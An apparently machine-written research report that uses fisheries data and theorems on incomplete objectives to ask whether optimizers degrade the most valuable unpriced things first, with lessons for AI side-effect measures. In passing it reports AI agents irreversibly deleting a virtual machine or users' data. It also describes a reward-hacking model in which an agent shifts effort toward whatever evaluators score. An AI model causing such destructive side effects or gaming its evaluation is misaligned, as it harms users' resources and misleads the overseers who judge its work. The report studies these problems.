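# Do optimizers degrade the most valuable things their objectives ignore? Evidence from fisheries and lessons for AI side-effect measures

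## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

People who set a goal for a machine, a firm or a fishing fleet almost always leave out some of the things they care about, and whatever pursues the goal then has no reason to protect those things. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade, mostly by asking whether the omitted things are damaged. A narrower question is which of them are damaged most, and in particular whether they are the ones people value most.

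A fleet paid by the tonne of cod earns as much from one 30-kilogram female as from fifteen 2-kilogram females, but the cod stock loses far more reproduction when the large one is caught. *Fish reproductive-energy output increases disproportionately with body size*, by Barneche, Robertson and colleagues, pools data on 342 species of marine fish and estimates that the large cod lays more eggs than about 28 of the small ones, which together weigh 56 kilograms. Her eggs are also bigger and richer in energy. In cod, the energy in a batch of eggs rises roughly as the mother's weight to the power 1.33, so fifteen times the weight gives about 37 times the energy (15^1.33 ≈ 37). Reproduction rose faster than weight in 95% of the species. Per tonne landed, catching the large cod therefore removes about two and a half times as much egg energy from the stock as catching the small ones.

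A crew paid by the tonne is indifferent to eggs. Which cod it kills depends on the net, the fishing ground and the price per kilo, none of which need be related to eggs. The fleet therefore won't necessarily catch the large fish.

### The basic terms

An *optimizer* is any process that searches for ways to raise a score, and that score is its *objective*. The term covers AI systems, firms and fishing fleets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the related term "agent" in a similarly broad way in *If We Succeed* (2022), applying it to robots, corporations, nations and even thermostats. He describes the usual way of building AI as a "standard model" in which people fix the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks this works for Go but goes wrong in the real world, where people have very little chance of writing down the objective completely. A *proxy*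 is an objective that stands in for what people want but captures only part of it.

An *unpriced feature* is something people value whose loss does not lower the optimizer's score on its objective. The price need not be in money. For a cleaning robot that scores points for a clean floor, dirt is priced and vases are not. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses "unmentioned attributes" for nearly the same thing. The terms differ because losing something the objective never mentions may still lower the score later. For an owner who expects to fish the same bank for thirty years, every lost egg reduces the future catch, so eggs are priced even if no contract mentions them. They are unpriced for a crew hired for one season.

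A *unit* is one instance of a resource, such as a fish, a file or a plot of land. The *take* is the probability that the optimizer removes or damages a given unit. If a fleet kills 30% of the large cod on a fishing bank and 10% of the small cod, the take is 0.3 for large cod and 0.1 for small cod.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

- The *decline claim*: unpriced features decline under optimization.
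- The *across-features claim*: among several unpriced features, the ones people value most decline first or furthest.
- The *within-feature claim*: within one unpriced feature, the most valuable units go first.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave an early version of the decline claim. When a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. This argument gives no reason to expect a valuable variable to fare worse than a trivial one.

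The size of a loss can depend heavily on how the lost items rank in value. Suppose a fishing bank holds ten cod. Two are large and produce 37 units of egg energy each, and eight are small and produce one unit each, for a total of 82. If a fleet catches the two large fish, egg production falls by 90%. If it catches two small ones, production falls by about 2%, and if it catches two at random, production falls by 20% on average. The decline claim is true whichever fish are caught, but the within-feature claim is true only when the large ones are caught, which causes more than four times the average loss from a random catch.

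The same fleet may also scrape the seabed and drown seabirds in its gear. The across-features claim is that, of the eggs, the seabed and the birds, whichever people care about most will suffer most. This can be true where the within-feature claim is false, for example if a trawl ruins a much-loved reef but catches cod of every size at the same rate.

Both rankings matter only if the optimizer stops before the end. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, an optimization that settles on a final state leaves every unmentioned attribute at its minimum, regardless of which declined first. But most optimizers stop earlier, because a quota fills up, money runs out or somebody switches the machine off, and what is left then depends on the order of loss. The decline claim is the best established of the three. This report is mainly about the across-features and within-feature claims, which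 are more open.

### Valuable to whom, and for what?

How valuable a fish is depends on who is valuing it and for what purpose. A crew values a 30-kilogram cod for the money it brings, an angler who wants a trophy may value it more, and the stock gains a great many eggs from it. These measures need not rank fish in the same order. For fisheries, this report will mostly use "valuable" to mean a fish's contribution to the future stock, measured by the number of young fish descended from it that survive to join the stock. Fishery biologists use the word this way too. According to *Analysis of bigmouth buffalo Ictiobus cyprinellus spawning phenology in Minnesota*, large females may be "more valuable to the reproductive success of the population", and size limits on catches rest mainly on that assumption.

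Eggs are only a rough guide to value in this sense, since most never become adult fish. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Two fishery scientists help explain allometric vs isometric scaling in fishery management* accepts that large females lay more eggs for their weight than small ones. There, Ray Hilborn, a fisheries professor at the University of Washington, calculates that this changes little for managers. They commonly aim for the fishing rate that would cut a stock's egg production to 40% of its unfished level, and they usually calculate that rate by assuming that egg production is proportional to weight. If large females in fact lay disproportionately many eggs, the same rate leaves 36%. Young fish survive better when there are fewer of them, so in Hilborn's cod example the number joining the stock drops only from about 85% to about 83% of its maximum. A reader's comment under the piece adds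 that the growth curve in the cod data levels off at around 12 kilograms, which makes a 30-kilogram cod exceptional. With the same exponent of 1.33, a 12-kilogram female lays about 1.8 times as many eggs as her weight in 2-kilogram females, compared with 2.5 times for a 30-kilogram female.

Pedigree studies, which use genetics to trace young fish back to their parents, give another reason for caution. *Demographic patterns of walleye (Sander vitreus) reproductive success in a Wisconsin population* compares large pedigrees of three species that scatter their eggs in the water: walleye, coral grouper and lake sturgeon. Larger females may well leave more offspring each, but the effect may be modest, and smaller fish largely make up for it by being more numerous. The number of small fish doesn't affect the within-feature claim, which is about value per unit, because small fish can together supply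 most of the next generation even if each is worth less than a large one. A modest effect would matter, though, because if the best fish are only slightly better than the rest, losing them first does only slightly more harm than losing any others.

### Side effects, and the idea of penalizing change

The corresponding problem in AI research is *side effects*, which are changes an AI system makes to its environment that its task did not call for. This formulation comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which imagines a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything the robot could damage.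 An agent whose objective leaves out parts of its environment might cause major disruption to them for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalizing "change to the environment" in general. The agent would still act, but it would either prefer ways of reaching its goal that disturb less or have a limited "budget" of impact. Both versions are now called *impact regularization*. The designer adds to the objective a *side-effect measure*, a formula that scores how much the agent has changed its environment.

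Change is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, but this would make the agent resist every change, including those that other people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the agent had stood still avoids this problem, but standing still can also do harm, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. The measured change also depends on how the room is described. A spinning fan is constant under one description and always changing under another. They also considered penalizing the agent's influence, using an information-theoretic measure called empowerment, which tracks how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. But empowerment can greatly understate an agent's impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds just one bit, because the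 agent can only press it or leave it alone.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, later described a structure that most proposals share. The designer chooses a *baseline* (the state of the world with which the measure compares the actual one), a way to score the deviation from it, and a weight for the resulting penalty. They also gave an example in which a smaller change does more harm. An AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste has reason to choose the reaction that yields the least waste by mass, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would have released only oxygen. Changing the weight does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

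Since some changes are harmless or welcome, penalizing all of them needs a justification. Amodei and colleagues argued that we should expect side effects to be negative on average, because they tend to move the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. For example, a random change to a room that people have arranged to suit themselves is more likely to be very bad than very good. They acknowledged that avoiding side effects is a proxy for the real aim of avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on other people, so a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented.

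Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In one simulation, a robot enters a room that Alice has been walking around in and finds an intact vase in the middle. Alice would probably have broken the vase if she hadn't been avoiding it, so the robot infers that she cares about vases and walks around it. In another simulated room, the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival is no evidence of her wishes, and the robot breaks it on the way to its own goal. The status quo is therefore much better evidence of what people want for things they could easily have damaged but didn't than for things they never came near.

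The argument from the status quo is also about an average. It supports the decline claim and gives a reason for caution about change in general, but it doesn't show whether the most precious things are harmed more than the rest. An optimizer's changes aren't random, either. The robot breaks the vase that is in its way. The harm will be worse than the average if the things in its way tend to be the ones people prize, and milder if people keep their best vases on a high shelf.

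Side effects of this kind now happen in ordinary use. In cloud-computing tasks that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes, OpenAI's model GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which is irreversible. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined safety failures of AI coding agents that users had reported on the software platform GitHub, and found data loss in 31.1% of them. (That is a share of reported failures, not of all the work such agents do.)

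### Why fisheries are a useful test

There is seldom a record of what a deleted file was worth compared with the files that survived. Fisheries provide more evidence. The objective is fairly clear, since fleets fish for landed weight or the money it brings. Fleets and governments record landings, which biologists can combine with surveys to estimate the catch by age and size, although discarded and unreported fish are a gap in the data. Biologists can also measure the fish that remain, sometimes over decades. *Life history change in response to fishing and an introduced predator* compared specimens of a small Lake Victoria fish, *Rastrineobola argentea*, from 1966, 1992 and 2008–2010. For their size, females carried about 42% more eggs in the latest period than in 1966. Fishing was not the only change, since the lake also had an introduced predator, and in nearby Lake Kyoga egg numbers were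 much the same before and after a commercial fishery developed. Experiments can help to separate such causes. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* reports on zebrafish harvested by size in the laboratory. Larger females were more likely to spawn and laid more eggs, though their eggs were smaller.

The weakest point is the value assigned to each fish. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, an analysis of commercial stocks by age class, assumes that every kilogram of spawning fish contributes equally to the next generation, because evidence is lacking on how reproductive success varies with age. On that assumption, one 30-kilogram cod is worth fifteen 2-kilogram cod. Fish also breed and pass on their traits, unlike files, so some effects of fishing on a stock have no direct counterpart in the damage an AI system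 does to a disk.

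## What do the theorems on incomplete objectives prove?

Well-known theorems support the decline claim. Russell stated the idea informally in his remark about unconstrained variables, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of it in a mathematical model. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, Rohin Shah described their paper as a formalization of Russell's point.

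### The model

A person wants to improve the world but can act on it only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person wants more of. The person's utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a lower bound.

A function C measures how far a state exceeds the available resources, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. C also rises with every attribute. This assumption matters because it means that the attributes compete for resources, and reducing any of them frees resources the robot can use for others.

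The person cannot write down all of U, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and in the long run the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path at this stage.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a page. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from ad revenue and engagement quality.

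Suppose the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. As illustrative starting values, let ad revenue and engagement be 2 each and diversity and well-being 6 each. Utility is then 16, and the squares add up to 80, which is below the limit of 100. The system can therefore raise ad revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering anything else, which brings utility to 19.5. After that, it can raise them only by lowering diversity or well-being. If it lowers both equally, utility rises slightly to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. At the end, ad revenue and engagement are at 7.1, diversity and well-being are at zero, and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot has the same shape, and they find an eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

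### Every omitted attribute ends at its minimum

Theorem 1 generalizes that last state. If the path settles to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose the system has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, which does not depend on diversity. Using the freed resource to increase ad revenue would then give a feasible state with a higher proxy score. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, so the system would not have settled there.

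Russell's remark was looser, since he wrote only "often", and an extreme can be high or low. In the theorem, the omitted attributes always go to the minimum because of the assumption about C. The theorem doesn't cover an omitted attribute that uses none of the resource, or one that rises as a by-product of raising the proxy.

The proof never uses the assumption that U rises with every attribute. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the theorem therefore also covers proxies chosen for their correlation with the real goal. Suppose someone cares only about x but optimizes y because the two have risen together in the past. If x and y draw on the same resource, optimizing y drives x to its minimum and the correlation breaks.

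Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 "not surprising" and add that the final state it describes may not be suboptimal. An attribute at its minimum is a disaster only if the minimum is bad and what people gained in exchange doesn't make up for it.

### When does utility fall?

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss outweighs the gain. Ignoring the lower bounds, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must form a compact set for every u. Since C and U are continuous, this means that the set is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than u.

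If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimization eventually brings utility below u, provided the lower bound of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. The argument resembles the first proof. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from there frees resources to raise a mentioned one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so the state the optimizer finally reaches must have utility below u. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

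Neth gives an example in which the feasible set is not compact. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows one more unit of y, which contributes twice as much utility. This holds however much x it gives up, so the optimizer does exactly what people would want even though its objective omits x.

Diminishing returns rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility people gain per extra unit of resource spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). They show that compactness holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero; if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute; and if an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount of resource. The mentioned attributes then yield less and less utility per unit of resource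 while the omitted ones get scarcer, so the trade must eventually lower utility.

Neth's first objection is that an optimizer may never reach that point. Suppose utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraints are that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and that x and y cannot go below zero. Compactness holds. The optimizer ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25, since 2^4.25 + 2^0 ≈ 20. If the world started at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility has risen from 4 to about 4.25, and people are better off than if they had done nothing. "The lower bound rescues us", Neth writes. In this second case, y starts too close to its minimum for its loss to outweigh the gain in x.

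The second objection is that requiring compactness excludes reasonable utility functions. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped curve can keep utility between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the optimizer ends up at the same corner, but compactness fails. Every state has utility of at least 0, so for u = 0 the set that must be compact contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint, and that set has no lower bound. The same happens with any utility function that puts a limit on how bad things can get.

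Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that is best for people has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the optimizer ends with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum, so it does not end in a best state. In the example, the best state has x and y both at about 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64. The utility of the optimizer's final state is about 2.4 lower, wherever it started.

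*Actual Balance* is stronger. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimization then leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. The condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Both conditions allow utility to have a floor, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

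Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness, but it comes close to stating the conclusion. An optimizer does harm if it removes the last of some omitted thing and that loss is worse than anything the optimizer could give in return. Theorem 1 establishes the removal. The claim that the loss would be that bad is a judgement about the particular thing, which is easy to accept for the spawning fish in a cod stock but harder for the variety of fonts on a website. Neth defends the condition in general by suggesting that the world is already fairly well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. Amodei and colleagues reasoned similarly when they expected side effects to be negative on average.

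### Proxies that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute people care about in an objective is not enough to solve the problem. It studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with each of these attributes but may weigh them differently from the way people do.

Suppose people's utility from two attributes is 2a + b, while the optimizer maximizes a + 2b. Neither attribute can be negative, and a + b can be at most 10. People would do best with a at 10 and b at 0, which gives them a utility of 20. The optimizer instead sets b to 10, which gives them a utility of 10 and leaves a at its minimum of 0, even though the objective includes a.

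Call a state *efficient* if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy reliably brings utility down to a level η or below exactly when people value at least one efficient state at η or less. In the small example, every efficient state has a + b = 10, and the worst gives people a utility of 10, so no tradeoff proxy can force utility below 10. In the paper's own illustration, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. One efficient state has the most meals and no satisfaction, and it is the optimum of some proxy that rises with both attributes.

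These existence results show that a proxy can include every attribute and still be bad. Cross and colleagues note that the results do not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. A tradeoff proxy also offers some protection that a proxy with gaps does not, because the optimizer always heads for an efficient state and so never ends up sacrificing one attribute without a gain in another.

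### Two remedies, and stopping early

The first of two solutions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to U with the unmentioned attributes fixed at those values, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the recommendation example, with diversity and well-being held at 6, the system raises ad revenue and engagement to 3.7 and stops at a utility of 19.5. The proof takes one line, but the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard, and they see the early work on impact penalties, which restricts change to the world as a whole, as an attempt at it.

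The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing on its own, because the robot could destroy an enormous amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person first has a chance to react. In the worst case, the best policy is therefore to switch the robot off at once.

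Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it never changes attributes more than its gain in the proxy requires. The person can then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any gain in such a proxy also raises utility, because the robot moves resources from things people care less about at the margin to things they care more about. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.25 for ad revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for the other two, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. The person has to notice this in time, and the robot has to move slowly enough between checks.

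The strongest result comes from combining the remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. If U is concave and C is convex, the world converges to the best feasible state.

Neth objects that all this requires the person to measure every attribute and its sensitivity at some point, when people usually use a proxy because they can't. He suggests the more modest policy of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping when things start to get worse. The person then needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, since harm may appear late or have some other cause.

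Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also support holding back, but with a different argument. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

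### None of this fixes the order of loss

Theorems 1 and 2 concern only where the path leads in the long run. Neth notes that any conclusion about rates of convergence requires substantive assumptions about the path.

A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the world has three attributes, x, y and z, none of which can be negative, and x + 2y + z can be at most 10. The world starts at (2, 3, 2), which uses the whole resource, and the proxy is x. By Theorem 1, the optimizer ends at (10, 0, 0).

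Suppose also that the optimizer first gives up whatever frees the most resource per unit, an assumption that is in none of the theorems. Cutting one unit of y frees two units of resource and cutting one unit of z frees one, so the optimizer cuts y first and gains two units of x for each unit of y. If people weigh (x, y, z) as (1, 5, 1), cutting one unit of y means they gain 2 and lose 5, a net loss of 3. If they weigh the attributes as (1, 1, 5), they gain 2 and lose 1, a net gain of 1. The optimizer does the same thing in both cases because neither its objective nor the constraint includes people's weights.

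The table gives people's utility at several points, including one on the route of an optimizer that cuts z first.

| State (x, y, z) | Utility with weights (1, 5, 1) | Utility with weights (1, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (2, 3, 2) | 19 | 15 |
| y used up first (8, 0, 2) | 10 | 18 |
| z used up first (4, 3, 0) | 19 | 7 |
| End (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |

Theorem 1 determines only the last row. Someone with the second set of weights who switches the robot off halfway may have gained 3 or lost 8, depending on which attribute the robot cut first. Requiring the robot to be efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense doesn't determine which it cuts first either. In both (4, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 0), x has risen to 4. Reaching the first state takes one unit of y and reaching the second takes two units of z, so neither changes every attribute as little as the other does, and both count as efficient.

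The added assumption is plausible in some settings and arbitrary in others. If an AI agent needs space on a full disk and each deletion takes about the same effort, it will free the space fastest by deleting the largest files. But for a continuous quantity such as well-being, the resource freed "per unit" depends on the size of the unit. If we measure y in units half as large, each one frees as much resource as a unit of z, so the optimizer no longer has a reason to start with y.

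One recent theorem does rank the damage, though it assumes an agent that partly shares people's priorities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators score only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the scores, rather than people's real priorities, drive the agent's behaviour. If people give a dimension weight w and the evaluators reward it with weight r, the agent gives it weight λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluators don't score the dimension, r is zero and the agent gives it weight (1 − λ)w.

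Wang and Huang measure distortion as the agent's weight on a dimension divided by people's weight on it. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unscored dimension, lower than for any scored one. With λ at 0.5, the agent gives each unscored dimension half the weight people give it. If quality grows with the square root of effort, all the unscored dimensions lose the same percentage of their quality. People lose more on the dimensions they value more, even though the agent distorts them all equally. Wang and Huang also note that the ranking can change when effort turns into quality more readily on some dimensions than on others. The technology can then matter as much as values, as in the example with x, y and z.

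The theorems are even further from proving the within-feature claim. Each attribute in these models is a single number, such as the total egg production of a cod stock, with no better or worse units inside it. If each fish were its own attribute, Theorem 1 would predict an empty fishing bank, but again not which fish went first. To predict whether the valuable fish go first, we need to know whether the units an optimizer has most reason to take, or can take most easily, also tend to be the valuable ones. We can measure this with the covariance between take and value.

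## What decides whether the most valuable units go first?

Suppose a fishing ground holds 100 fish. Eighty are small and worth 1 each to the future stock, and twenty are large and worth 6 each. Together they are worth 200, or 2 per fish on average. A boat takes 20 fish. The table shows three possible catches.

| Catch | Fish left | Total value left | Mean value of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 16 small, 4 large | 64 small, 16 large | 160 | 2 |
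| Targeted: 10 small, 10 large | 70 small, 10 large | 130 | 1.625 |
| Reverse: 20 small | 60 small, 20 large | 180 | 2.25 |

Each catch removes a fifth of the fish and leaves 80. The even catch removes 20% of the value, the targeted catch 35%, and the reverse catch 10%. Someone who counts only the remaining fish can't tell the three catches apart.

### The take-value covariance

Let v be a unit's value and h its take, and let v̄ and h̄ be their averages over all the units present at the start. A unit survives with probability 1 − h, so it contributes (1 − h)v to the expected value left. The average contribution is v̄ minus the average of hv.

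The covariance of take and value, Cov(h, v), is the average of hv minus h̄v̄. It is positive when more valuable units tend to have a higher take, and negative when they tend to have a lower one. The value left per original unit is therefore v̄(1 − h̄) − Cov(h, v). Dividing by the share of units that survive, 1 − h̄, gives

mean value of survivors = v̄ − Cov(h, v) / (1 − h̄).

The targeted catch takes 10/80 = 0.125 of the small fish and 10/20 = 0.5 of the large fish, an average of 0.2 across all fish. The average of hv is 0.8 × 0.125 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.7, so the covariance is 0.7 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.3. The survivors' mean value is 2 − 0.3/0.8 = 1.625, as in the table. The covariance is zero for the even catch and −0.2 for the reverse catch.

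The same algebra splits the expected total loss into two parts. With N units at the start, the expected loss is the number taken times v̄, plus N × Cov(h, v). The first part is the expected loss from a random catch of the same size, and the second is the extra loss due to which units were taken. For the targeted catch, the loss is 20 × 2 + 100 × 0.3 = 70.

Ecologists already use a split of this kind to study the loss of species. Fox (2006), in *Detailed derivation of the Price Equation partition, and a worked example*, gives each species a weight of 1 if it persists and 0 if it disappears. In the worked example, four plant species contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to some function of an ecosystem, such as its productivity, and the first two die out. Losing two average species would have lowered the total by 5. These two were below average, so their loss lowers it by 2 less than that. The survivors'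 contributions also change, one from 3 to 2 and the other from 4 to 6, which adds 1. Overall, the total falls by 2, from 10 to 8.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows that a covariance of this type equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating survival to the trait. Its size here therefore depends on both how steeply the take rises with value and how much the units differ in value. If the large fish were worth 2 each instead of 6, the targeted catch would remove 25% of the bank's value, compared with 20% for an even catch. The pedigree studies of walleye and other species hint at a modest gap of this kind.

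A positive covariance is also a tendency across all the units, so the most valuable units can be exceptions. A net that kills many large fish but cannot hold the few giants still has a positive covariance if the other large fish account for enough of the value.

A small catch can include many large fish by chance. If the boat picks its 20 fish at random, it gets four large ones on average, but about one catch in six contains six or more, and about one in 1,500 contains ten or more. Ten large fish in a single catch are therefore good evidence that large fish are more likely to be caught, but six are not.

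### A form of the Price equation

The formula is a version of one in Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970), which showed that selection changes the average frequency of a gene by Cov(z, q)/z̄, where q is the gene's frequency in each parent and z is the parent's number of offspring. The formula above follows if z is instead the probability of survival, 1 − h, and q is value. It has a minus sign because a higher take means lower survival. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (2025) makes the same link by defining an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, which leaves only survival when there are no births.

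Price saw that his equation applied outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes much during it, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who pass it.

If the survivors' values change, the full Price equation adds a second term for that change. Suppose that after the targeted catch the 70 remaining small fish find more food and grow until each is worth 1.5. The mean value of the survivors rises from 1.625 to about 2.06, slightly above the mean before the catch. A biologist who surveyed the bank only before the catch and after the regrowth would see no sign that the boat had taken the large fish disproportionately. The covariance describes which units were taken, so it should use each unit's value at the time of the take.

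In Gardner's view, the Price equation defines selection but does not predict it. Some biologists think the equation is empty. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner responds that a child learning football does need to hear that the aim is to outscore the other team. Frank agrees that the equation only re-expresses a total in another form, but argues that this is useful when it reveals previously hidden relations.

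The critics' point applies to the within-feature claim. The formula is true for any values and takes, so it cannot show that the covariance is positive. It only identifies the covariance as the quantity to measure.

One measurement also can't predict later rounds, because, as Frank notes, the abstract equation lacks the information needed to follow selection through several rounds. Suppose the boat returns to the bank after the targeted catch, with no regrowth, and again takes 12.5% of the small fish and half of the large ones. The covariance falls from 0.3 to about 0.21 because fewer large fish remain. A biologist who began measuring after decades of fishing could find a covariance near zero simply because the best fish were already gone.

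### Three routes to a positive covariance

An optimizer that gives no weight to an unpriced feature can still take its best units first, for at least three reasons.

**The trait people value also raises the optimizer's payoff.** A large fish carries more eggs and weighs more. A crew paid by weight with time to land only 20 fish will choose the 20 large ones, which leaves 80 fish worth 80 in total. An optimizer favors whatever gives the highest payoff per unit of the resource it is short of. If the crew is short of hold space instead of time, and every kilo fetches the same price, a large fish earns no more than the small fish that would fill the same space, so the crew no longer has this reason to prefer it.

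Value and take can also both rise with size without take rising with value. For example, a boat may target large fish on a ground where most of the large fish are males, and so spare the females that lay most of the eggs. If r₁ is the correlation between size and value and r₂ the correlation between size and take, the correlation between take and value is certain to be positive only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. With both at 0.8, it is at least 0.28. With both at 0.6, it could be as low as −0.28. Unless both correlations are strong, the fact that an optimizer selects for a trait associated with value is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the most valuable units go first.

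**The valuable trait makes the unit easier to take.** A trawl's mesh lets small fish escape and holds large ones, so the crew doesn't need to prefer large fish to catch them selectively. A manual from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, estimates the length at which a trawl retains half the fish by multiplying the mesh size by a constant for the species. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* likewise assumes that fishing mortality starts once a fish is large enough for the gear to catch.

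The most valuable units can go first even when nobody wants them. Larsen, Williams and Kremen (2005), in *Extinction order and altered community structure rapidly disrupt ecosystem functioning*, studied bees that pollinate plants in California and dung beetles that bury dung on newly created islands in Venezuela. According to *Multifunctional redundancy*, the larger-bodied species were both more prone to extinction and better at pollinating or burying dung. Habitat loss was enough to remove the most useful species disproportionately.

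Larger fish are not always easier to catch. Some gear catches medium-sized fish best and misses the largest. This is hard to detect from catches alone, because old fish may be scarce in the net either because they escaped it or because they had already died. In *A review of estimation methods for natural mortality and their performance*, Maunder, Hamel and colleagues list this ambiguity as one reason natural mortality is so difficult to estimate.

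**Value builds up slowly, so uniform pressure removes it.** Fishery biologists usually describe deaths with two yearly rates, natural mortality M and fishing mortality F. If both rates are constant and fishing starts at age zero, the share of young fish that survive to age a is exp(−(M + F)a). With M = 0.2 and no fishing, 368 of every 1,000 young fish reach age 5 and 50 reach age 15. With fishing at F = 0.2 for fish of every age, 135 reach age 5, a cut of 63%, and between two and three reach age 15, a cut of 95%.

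Each year this fleet kills about 16% of the fish of each age, so its take-value covariance for any single year is zero. But a 15-year-old fish has survived three times as many years of fishing as a 5-year-old. We can apply the covariance formula to this cumulative effect by comparing the fished stock with the one that would exist without fishing, and counting the share missing at each age as the take. At age a that share is 1 − exp(−Fa), which rises with age, so the covariance is positive if value rises with age too. If a 5-year-old is worth 1 and a 15-year-old 6, fishing reduces the number of fish at these two ages by 67% and their combined value by 77%.

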